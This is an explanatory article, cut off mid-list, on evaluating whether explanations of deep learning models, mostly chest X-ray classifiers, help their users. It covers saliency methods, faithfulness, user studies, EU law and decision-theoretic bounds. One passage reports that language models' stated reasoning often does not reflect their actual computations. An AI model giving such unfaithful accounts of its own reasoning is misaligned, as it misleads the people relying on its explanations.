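# How to tell whether an explanation of a deep learning model is useful to the people who receive it

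## What explanations of deep learning models are and how they are evaluated

A deep learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose how the layers fit together, but a training procedure sets the numbers inside them, called parameters, by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. An explanation of such a model is information for a person about why it produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. People who use explanations include the model's developers, doctors, auditors and people affected by a decision. They may want to decide whether to follow an output, look for faults, or contest a result. The field that develops these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI, and it has produced many more methods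 than tests of whether the methods help anyone.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network that takes a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a probability for each of nine diagnoses. The network has 6,963,081 parameters. Anyone with the file can print them, but a doctor could not learn from them why one patient scored high. A traditional medical risk score might have ten coefficients, each attached to a named variable such as age. In the network, no parameter stands for "cloudy patch in the lower lung", and the effect of each parameter depends on the values of the others.

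What stays hidden this way can affect how well a network works at other hospitals. In the data that Zech and colleagues used, 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) To test whether networks exploit this difference, they built training sets that differed only in how unevenly the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, its AUC was 0.899 on the same hospitals and 0.641 on the third system. The network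 had apparently learned, in part, to recognize the hospital.

A model can still perform much worse when it is moved to a new site. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two newer networks on NIH images. With the same cut-off, one detected 42% of edema cases at NIH but under 1% at Stanford.

### The main kinds of explanation

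Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a colored overlay called a heat map or saliency map. Chapagai and colleagues used three common methods that work quite differently.

Grad-CAM starts from the last stage where the network still keeps a rough grid of the image. In one network, this grid was 10 by 10 cells, and each cell held 1,024 values, called channels. The method calculates how much the score for a finding would rise if a given channel rose, and uses that as the channel's weight. The map value in a cell is M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v), where Aₖ(u,v) is the value of channel k in that cell and wₖ is that channel's weight. Negative totals are set to zero.

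LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into patches, blanks out random selections of them (1,000 variants per image in this study), and records the model's score for each variant. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which patches were present, and each patch's weight in the formula is its attribution. Someone who can only query a model can therefore use LIME, whereas Grad-CAM requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders often cannot get.

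SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players according to what each adds, on average, over all the orders in which they could join. For an image, the players are pixels and the payoff is the model's score. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for an image, so Chapagai and colleagues estimated it from gradients, using 50 other radiographs for comparison.

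Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME can disagree. For one network, how much Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the chest correlated well with how much SHAP maps did (0.657 to 0.792), while LIME correlated weakly with both.

Other explanations don't use scores. Some show similar examples, such as past X-rays that the network represents in nearly the same way as the current one, together with their diagnoses. A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the input that would change the output, for example removing the cloudy patch from the X-ray so that the network outputs "no pneumonia". Unlike a heat map, which marks only where the evidence lies, a counterfactual also shows what would have to be different there.

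An explanation can also describe the model's internal features. Researchers usually look for these with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) named the entries by finding the X-rays that activated each one most, collecting radiologists' reports on those X-rays, and having a language model summarize what the reports had in common.

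*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) tested such descriptions on a model that drafts X-ray reports. A language model predicted, from the description alone, whether a feature would be active on new cases. Of 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of chance. The procedure therefore produced no dependable description for most features. The successes included features for chest tubes, twisted or calcified aortas, and the use of the word "however".

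Finally, a language model that reads X-rays can generate an explanation of its own answer, either afterwards or as step-by-step reasoning on the way to it. These explanations are the easiest kind for users to read, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that they come from the same text-generating process as the answer, with no special access to how that process works. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that stated reasoning is often disconnected from the model's actual computations, and that leading image-reading models can score well on benchmarks without being given the images. A fluent description of a shadow on the lung is therefore only weak evidence that the shadow affected the model's answer.

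### Faithful, convincing, useful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drives the model's output. It is persuasive (many papers write "plausible") to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines persuasiveness as independent of whether the model is right or the explanation is faithful. A third property, usefulness, is how much the explanation improves what the user can do.

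An explanation can be faithful, convincing or helpful without being the other two. A list of all 6,963,081 parameters and every multiplication the network performed on one patient's X-ray would be as faithful as an explanation can be, but it would neither convince a radiologist nor help them.

An explanation can look convincing even if it barely depends on what the model learned. In a well-known experiment on photographs, reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' trained parameters with random ones and redrew the heat maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. On an X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and heart and look sensible whatever the network had learned. Another method, Grad-CAM, passed the test. It passed again when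 Chapagai and colleagues repeated a version of the test on chest X-rays. After they randomized the final layer, the new maps bore almost no relation to the old ones. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network learned, which is far from showing that the map represents it accurately.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, although the maps reflect nothing about how the classifier works. An X-ray classifier could have the same effect by highlighting random patches of lung when it is right and random patches of background when it is wrong. A green frame for right and a red frame for wrong would also work, even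 though nobody would mistake a frame for a reason. No one can build a perfect version without already knowing when the model errs, but any correlation between how sensible the maps look and how often the model is right will improve users' results.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether real heat maps look more sensible when a network is right. They examined 303,768 decisions by each of two networks on data from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect. As a stand-in for how sensible a map looks, the team measured how strongly it concentrated on the chest. This measure distinguished correct flags from false alarms with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.62, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for the network's own confidence. Adding it to an error detector based on confidence raised the detector's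 AUC by at most 0.011. For one network, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

This is probably because a confident false alarm, like a true finding, rests on strong evidence located in the chest. No radiologists looked at the maps in this study, and they might have noticed something the measure missed. Still, the result undercuts the idea that a map highlighting the right place should reassure anyone.

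Whether an explanation is useful also depends on who receives it. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an image came from, and some of its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. If the pneumonia network had produced such a map, a radiologist would have found it absurd as a sign of disease, but its developer would have had an excellent clue that the network was relying on something other than disease.

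### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

Researchers use indirect tests to judge whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this themselves would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure only how persuasive it is. Better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness either, as the invented heat map shows. In a common indirect test called erasure, researchers delete the parts of the input that the explanation scored highest and see whether the output changes.

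Such tests rest on different assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary with the task and the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared seven heat-map methods in breast imaging. Among the methods that explain a specific diagnosis, the same two consistently ranked highest, but their order depended on the design of the test.

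Erasure is even less reliable for language models. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a model may give the same answer after every relevant word is deleted, because it falls back on what it learned in training, and deleting a comma can change the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. It finds that language models' explanations of their own behavior do carry information by that standard. This definition is testable, but it captures only the parts of the model's process that show up in its behavior on related inputs. Experiments with people are needed to determine whether more faithful explanations give users a better understanding.

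Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strictly faithful explanations of deep models will ever exist, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. That seems right, and uses differ a lot. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. The defendant then has no way to contest the model's actual reasons.

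Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that users treat a language model's explanation of its answer as an argument to weigh. A doctor may be better placed to do this, because a doctor can check an argument for pneumonia against the X-ray, whether or not that argument drove the model's answer. They also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is in tension with this advice. The two claims are compatible only when the user can check the argument independently.

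### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out the standard scheme for testing explanations, with three levels that differ in who takes part and what they do.

The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do all or part of the real task. For example, radiologists would diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and the researcher would count their errors. A good study also includes human-written explanations as a baseline. These studies are hard to run because experts have little time and the experiment needs careful design, but they directly test the system's intended use. Results for radiologists reading chest X-rays may not apply to loan officers, however.

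Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, called proxy tasks, that laypeople can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, including when that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they work out how the input would have to change to change the output. Laypeople are easier and cheaper to recruit than experts, so studies can be larger. These studies suit general questions, such as which format people grasp fastest under time pressure, but they cannot show by themselves that an explanation will help a radiologist miss fewer pneumonias.

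Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher computes a formal measure as a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses or how much the model's output changes when the features it marks as important are erased. This costs little and needs no ethics approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where earlier experiments with people have already validated the type of model or measure, where a method is still immature, or where human experiments would be unethical. They considered it an open problem which formal measures predict success in which applications.

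Researchers often stop at this level. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents an X-ray classifier built on about 5,000 internal patterns and concludes that such models can be both accurate and interpretable. At that point, the patterns had no descriptions in words, and the planned evaluation by radiologists on 100 cases had not yet taken place.

### How rarely people take part

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how often researchers test explanations on people. They worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human evaluation. The team read those, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237, or 0.7% of the original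 18,254, included some kind of human study.

The figure is best read as a minimum. The search covered only titles and abstracts. To be among the 253, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" right before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "User study" and "participants" did not match, so the search could miss a paper that described a large experiment in those words. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The search also left out reviews, workshop papers and work in languages other than English. The total includes papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, where Suh and colleagues accept that a user test is probably unnecessary.

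Narrower searches find more user studies. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, did search for "user study" and "participant", and found 97 papers with human evaluations in five years of just nine conferences. Those nine are unlikely to account for close to three quarters of all such work. The survey *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) found that one in five papers had a user study and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few persuasive examples. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search could be off by a factor of ten, which would raise their figure to 7%. The true share is uncertain, but even the highest of these estimates leaves four in five papers without a user study.

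Human studies can also be poor tests. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report their number of participants, and many recruited students instead of pilots, doctors or security experts.

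## Establishing who will use the explanation and for what

A testable claim that an explanation is useful includes who will use it and which decision or action it should improve. It also includes what the user already knows and sees, how much time they have, and what result would count as success. No experiment could show that an explanation meets the requirement "Radiologists need to understand why the network flagged this X-ray", because it leaves out what radiologists would do differently once they understood.

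Who will use an explanation, and for what, can change which explanation is useful. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) reports an example from a designer of a supply-chain tool that predicts late deliveries. If a storm is causing the delay, the user can do nothing about it, but if the cause is minor, a quick phone call may fix it. This user needs an explanation that helps tell the two cases apart, which an accurate ranking of twenty factors might not do.

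### How needs differ between users

Four kinds of user might want an explanation of the same pneumonia network, and each would judge it by a different result.

| User | What they decide | What they already have | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to change the network or its training data | The network, its data and test results, but often little medical knowledge | Days or weeks | Finds a fault that ordinary testing missed |
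| Radiologist | Whether to report pneumonia in this patient | The X-ray, the patient's notes and medical training | Minutes at most | Makes fewer wrong reports |
| Patient | Whether to question the diagnosis | Their symptoms and the doctor's report | Days, but little wish to study the network | Questions wrong diagnoses more often than right ones |
| Auditor | Whether the hospital should go on using the network | Documents, and whatever access the developer grants | Weeks | Detects faults without raising many false alarms |

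A job title is only a starting point, because needs also differ within a role. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) found in *Gamut* that professional data scientists had different reasons for interpreting models and adapted their explanations to the audience, often making them simpler but less complete. Needs also change over time. The designers Liao and colleagues interviewed said people mostly ask about a model's training data and the meaning of its output when they start using it. In daily use, they ask about individual outputs, especially surprising ones.

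### Finding out what users want to know

The usual first step is to interview users, often with a prepared list of questions they might have about the model. To make such a list, Liao and colleagues wrote down the questions that each kind of explanation from existing methods could answer. Feature attribution answers "why this output?", and a counterfactual explanation answers "why not a different output?" or "what would have to change to get one?" Other questions concern how the model works overall, what data its developers used, what its output means and how often it is right.

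They then interviewed 20 designers and other staff who worked on AI products at IBM, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The participants first recalled questions that their users had asked. After that, they saw the list on virtual cards and, if time allowed, sorted the cards by priority. This order is worth copying because a list can suggest needs that people would not otherwise have mentioned. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the list. Some of the others were about how the system changes over time or what other people's experience with it had been.

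The question "Why this output?" often ranked at the top. Users tended to ask it when an output surprised them, so they often meant "why not the output I expected?", which feature attribution doesn't answer. One participant, working on a sales inventory management tool, complained that LIME could attribute a garment's poor sales forecast to its boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would do better. Questions about accuracy repeatedly ranked at the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI. Participants also dismissed confidence scores because users didn't know what to do with them.

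These designers all worked at one company and were speaking for their users, mostly about tools for high-stakes work. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed users directly. They spent an hour each with 20 people who used Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The group ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who did not know that the app used AI to people who worked with AI every day.

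Eight of the 20 participants wanted the app to show its confidence, information that the IBM designers had dismissed. The difference may be that a birder who sees a low score can look again, while an analyst with a deadline can't. The designers may also have misjudged what their users wanted. The two studies don't show which is true, which is a good reason to ask the users of the actual product.

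Kim and colleagues then showed participants mock-up explanations of three real identifications: a correct one, a mistake that an experienced birder might make, and a mistake that no person would make. Fourteen participants said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds on their own. Seven would use them to decide when to believe the app, four to give it better photos or recordings, and three to send its developers better feedback.

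Each of these uses needs its own test. To test whether an explanation teaches people about birds, a researcher has to take the app away and see how many birds they can name. The researcher can test whether it helps them decide when to believe the app by counting how often they accept right names and reject wrong ones. One participant, while criticizing heat maps and similar examples, proposed a test for the third use: "Does it make you take a different photo?" An explanation could pass one test and fail another. It could even do harm, as another participant pointed out, because a convincing explanation of a wrong name would teach a beginner the wrong bird.

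The favorite format, chosen by 14 participants, drew boxes around parts of the user's photo and matched each to a similar part of a photo the AI had seen before. Ten found the heat maps too coarse or uninformative, often because the maps "just" highlighted the bird. But the researchers had no access to Merlin's models and made up all the explanations, so the preferences show only what birders would like to see.

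*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to use interviews to design and test explanations. The design team identifies the users' main questions, picks explanation methods that can answer them, and later evaluates the result against the same questions. This makes the team less likely to make the common mistake of building heat maps because the software is available and then looking for someone who needs them. Answering users' questions may not improve a decision, so the team still has to specify which decision should improve.

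### Finding out what users already understand

Interviews are a poor way to learn whether people can read an explanation, because people who misread it may not know that they have. Watching them work with it is better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) did this with data scientists, who might be expected to have the least trouble. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their everyday work, then used the answers to build six problems into an exercise based on US census data from 1994, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

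In one of the problems, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless programmer might do to fill in missing values. This made the predictions spike at age 38. Eleven new participants received the data, a trained model, a tutorial and one of two tools, either SHAP or a model whose structure lets users plot the effect of each feature separately.

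On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Yet the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience gave similar results. When asked what the score on the chart for a single prediction represented, 5.6% described it accurately and 54.6% did not understand it at all. For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and the model as just as ready for use.

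This study used tabular data and models that were not deep networks, so the percentages may not carry over to deep models of images or text. Evidence on deep models was scarce at the time. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, found that most user studies relied on simple models and that few tested explanations of complex ones on non-experts. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a data scientist can read a SHAP chart. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts somewhat more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use.

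It also helps to find out what users do without an explanation. Several of the birders whom Kim and colleagues interviewed had played other animals' sounds or their own bird impressions to Merlin to see when it failed. Two had removed the location or trimmed a recording and watched how the answer changed. These are counterfactual experiments, yet the IBM designers could recall only three counterfactual questions from their users, perhaps because people prefer trying a change to asking about it. An explanation for such users has to add to what they can already learn by experimenting.

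### When users do not want an explanation

When Kim and colleagues gave the birders a list of questions about Merlin's AI, most either knew the answers or were curious about them. The researchers then asked how much effort they would make to find out. Ten of the 20 would not make much effort, though some would read a document or listen to a podcast if it was easy to find. One did not want to know how the AI reached its answers, because that would "ruin the mystique". A needs study that only asks what people are curious about will therefore overestimate demand for explanations.

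Users may also have good reasons not to want an explanation. A designer of a medical-imaging product at IBM said that doctors cared most about working without interruption, and that any added explanation made this harder. Another designer, who worked on a tool for recommending treatments, thought that explaining the recommendation was the wrong place to start, since doctors already know how to choose a treatment. They wanted help with the tasks surrounding that choice, such as finding a study whose patients resembled their own.

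*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) offers a theory of when people look for explanations, based on the psychology of information-seeking. In this theory, people estimate whether the information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. They may look for it if they expect a benefit, ignore it if they expect none, and avoid it if they expect harm.

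People can underestimate or overestimate the value of an explanation. Someone using an AI system for financial planning may skip a section on its limitations because reading it would make them anxious. Someone who has used an assistant for weeks may skip its explanations because they think they already know how it works. Another user may keep asking why a forecast is unfavorable, hoping to change the outcome, when the outcome depends on events they can't influence.

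*Not All Explanations Are Sought* presents no new data, so these are hypotheses about AI users, but Beretta and Rinzivillo cite workshop papers from 2025 that are consistent with them. In one, Shahu and colleagues reported that time pressure made people comply more with an AI system's suggestions, regardless of the explanation's quality. In another, Freiberger and colleagues described users who ranged from barely looking at explanations to exploring them in depth.

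Whether users have to open an explanation themselves affects how to design a test of its usefulness. Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points among people who read it, but only 20% of users open it. If those users benefit as much as anyone else would, the gain over all users is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. A study that shows every participant the explanation would measure a gain of 10 points. Anyone who claims that an explanation is useful should therefore specify whether users have to open it themselves.

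### What EU law requires for people affected by a decision

EU law partly determines what an explanation must achieve for people affected by automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects.

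The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading ruling on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, the company behind the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

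According to the Court of Justice, people must be given information about a decision mainly so that they can express their view of it and contest it. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement that the explanation be faithful. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its system, so a company that makes such decisions with a deep network must still explain it.

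The judges suggested that telling the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result could be enough. A company can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, even for a deep network by changing the input and running the model again. Which counterfactual is useful depends on what the customer wants to do. Learning that the system would have accepted her at a different address may give her grounds to object to its use of addresses, but if she wants a contract next month, it would be more useful to tell her about something she can change.

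The same case shows how much more an auditor may need. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the mathematical formula, the value assigned to the customer for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check that these were accurate, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after the customer's. The Court of Justice did not give the customer a general right to all of this. But a company that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

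The ruling does not specify how to establish that people can understand an explanation. A company could test this by giving fictional refusals, each with an explanation, to people without technical training. Some of the refusals would be based on a wrong entry in the applicant's data. The company would then count how many people could identify the data that mattered and object to the wrong entries.

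Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including decisions that a human makes with the system's help. Someone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

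Article 86 formally began to apply on August 2, 2026, along with most of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, which are defined in Chapter III, Section 1. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment has postponed Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. People therefore probably can't rely on Article 86 in practice until then. Even after that date, systems already on the market will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, although separate rules apply to systems intended for public authorities.

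### A completed use statement

The following statement is for a heat map added to a network that detects pneumonia. The thresholds are invented, and a hospital would have to set its own by weighing the harm of each kind of error. One IBM designer noted that doctors will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumor, so the statement limits missed cases more strictly than false alarms.

> The users are radiologists without training in machine learning, at a hospital that supplied none of the network's training images. When the network flags an X-ray, they decide whether to report pneumonia. They already see the X-ray, the patient's notes and the network's confidence score, and they know that about half of its flags are false alarms. They have about two minutes per X-ray and can click a button to open the heat map. The heat map is useful if it meets three conditions. Compared with radiologists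 who have everything except the heat map, those who can open it must wrongly report pneumonia in at least 5 fewer of every 100 flagged patients without pneumonia, miss at most 1 more of every 100 flagged patients with pneumonia, and take at most ten seconds longer per X-ray on average.

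## Calculating how much an explanation could help

The use statement for the pneumonia heat map sets a target of at least 5 fewer wrong reports per 100 flagged patients without pneumonia. If the hospital's radiologists wrongly report pneumonia in only 4 of those 100, no heat map can meet the target, and the hospital can find this out before anyone builds one. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) generalizes this check. It uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to calculate how much a decision could improve if people made the best possible use of the information available to them.

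### The decision problem

The researcher first writes down the actions open to the user, the states of the world the user is unsure about, and a utility function u(a,s), which scores each action a in each state s. The researcher also lists the information the user has, including the prior (how common each state is) and the features x of each case, such as an X-ray. To estimate how the features relate to the state, the researcher needs past cases whose true state is known.

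Guo and colleagues use the example of a physician deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. Doing no biopsy scores 0.5 either way, so a biopsy is worthwhile when the risk of disease is above 50%. Suppose that 30% of patients have the disease, and that the features split patients into two groups: 40% of them have a 60% risk, and the other 60% have a 10% risk. (These patient numbers are invented.)

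The baseline is the best average score for someone who knows only the prior:

R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a,s)]

A biopsy for everyone would score 0.30 on average and a biopsy for no one would score 0.50, so the baseline is 0.50.

The benchmark is the best average score for someone who also knows the features and what they imply about the risk:

R_X = Eₓ[maxₐ E[u(a,s) | x]]

This ideal reasoner does a biopsy on the high-risk group only and scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54.

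The difference, 0.04, is the theoretic value of explanation. A physician who would otherwise follow the best fixed rule, "never do a biopsy", can gain at most 0.04 from any explanation of these features. This maximum is the same for a heat map, a counterfactual or a paragraph of text, because it depends only on the decision problem. If it is very small, the researcher should look for a different problem before looking for a better explanation.

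### What users already do without the explanation

Physicians may already use much of the information in the features. To measure what they leave unused, the researcher collects decisions they made without the explanation and calculates how well an ideal reasoner who saw only those decisions would score. The human-complementary value is the benchmark minus this score.

The behavioral value is the explanation's actual effect on people. It is the average score of users randomly assigned to receive the explanation minus the average score of users randomly assigned not to receive it, and it can be negative.

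The table applies these definitions to three groups of physicians who see the patients described above.

| Patients who get a biopsy without the explanation | Physicians' score | Ideal reasoner's score from their decisions alone | Human-complementary value | Largest possible behavioral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the high-risk group | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| A random half of the high-risk group | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
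| The high-risk group and a random half of the low-risk group | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The first group has nothing left to gain. The third could gain 0.12, three times the theoretic value, because these physicians do worse than the best fixed rule. Telling them never to do a biopsy would alone gain 0.08. Guo and colleagues take such a result as a sign of a badly designed experiment, since stating the prior might have helped participants as much as the explanation did. A hospital with this result would have reason to try stating the prior first, because it is cheaper.

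### Results on real data

Guo and colleagues applied the method to hospital records from MIMIC-IV and chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The disease was cardiac dysfunction, which they identified from two blood tests, and they used the utilities from the biopsy example. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so there was room for explanations to help.

They also calculated how much an ideal reasoner could learn from an explanation alone, without the X-ray. Similar past cases carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, but all the explanations carried far less than the features did. Most of the possible gain would therefore have to come from helping doctors get more information from the X-ray itself.

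The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, but this figure is much less reliable than the first. No radiologist in the data had made the biopsy decision, so the team inferred the decisions by applying a rule to findings in the written reports, whose writers were not trying to predict blood tests. Taken literally, the figure would mean that the radiologists' judgments were worth almost nothing beyond the prior, which is hard to believe.

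The method better accounted for the results of two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations added little information to what their own decisions already reflected. Accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly on their own. Genuine explanations raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 points. But heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may have had little to do with the explanations' content. Guo and colleagues made these calculations after the results were known, which is an easier test than predicting them.

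The human-complementary value can also guide the design of an explanation. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that highlight the features through which an AI system's prediction adds information to people's own guesses. Among 421 people estimating house prices, these highlights reduced errors more than SHAP alone did. The researchers had disguised two of the six features to make sure that one of their models used information participants lacked, so the experiment shows that the approach can work but doesn't measure how often it will.

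### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has both. Call the prediction ŷ and the explanation z. Once x and ŷ are known, z is known too, so it cannot change the probability of any state:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

With the same probabilities, the ideal reasoner chooses the same action. If x includes everything the model received, even the prediction adds nothing.

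This reasoner already knows how likely disease is given any possible X-ray, which no radiologist does. An explanation might help a real radiologist in at least two ways. A heat map might draw their attention to a faint shadow they had overlooked. Or, if they are too pressed for time to weigh the evidence properly, an explanation might give them a quick way to judge whether the network is right. A heat map centered on a technician's metal token would be a good reason to discount the output, but only for someone who knows that the token has nothing to do with pneumonia. A user who didn't know this would need the explanation to state how likely the output is to be correct.

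People may not achieve the possible gain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that they may misinterpret an AI system's recommendations or give them too much or too little weight.

The proof does not apply when an auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs and the explanation draws on the model's internal activity. Such an explanation can tell even an ideal auditor something new.

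### Three assumptions to check

The first assumption is that the utilities are known. In the biopsy example, suppose doing no biopsy scores 0.3 instead of 0.5, because missing the disease is worse than first thought. The theoretic value then rises from 0.04 to 0.12. If doing no biopsy scores 0.6 or more, the theoretic value falls to zero, because a biopsy is no longer better even for the high-risk group. When the utilities are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest taking the lowest value over all possible decision thresholds. In this example the lowest value is zero, because some thresholds are so high or so low that the features never change the decision. Repeating the calculation over the range of scores that physicians consider reasonable would be more informative.

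The method also assumes that users know nothing relevant beyond the recorded features. A physician who can see how ill a patient looks might beat the benchmark. To test for this, the researcher gives the ideal reasoner the physicians' decisions as well as the features. If the score rises, the decisions contain information that the features don't, and the higher score becomes the new benchmark. This test can't detect private knowledge that physicians have but don't yet act on, and an explanation might prompt them to use it.

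Finally, there must be enough data. Almost every X-ray is unique, so a naive calculation would match each one to its own patient's outcome and appear to predict disease perfectly. In the biopsy example, the benchmark would then be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the theoretic value would be 0.15 instead of 0.04. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar X-rays, estimate each group's risk from half the data, and check the score on the other half. Grouping discards detail, so a doctor who looks at the full image could in principle do better. Their figure of 0.12 therefore estimates what this grouping can extract and is not a strict upper limit for doctors.

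### Simulated users

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, so it can't help a researcher choose between them. One cheap way to compare them before recruiting anyone is to train a computer program to do the user's task. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call this method SimEvals. It has three steps:

1. The researcher generates many examples of the task. Each contains exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, and is paired with the correct answer.
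2. A machine learning model, called the agent, trains on some of the examples, much as participants would practice.
3. The researcher measures the agent's accuracy on new examples, then repeats the process with a fresh agent for each explanation.

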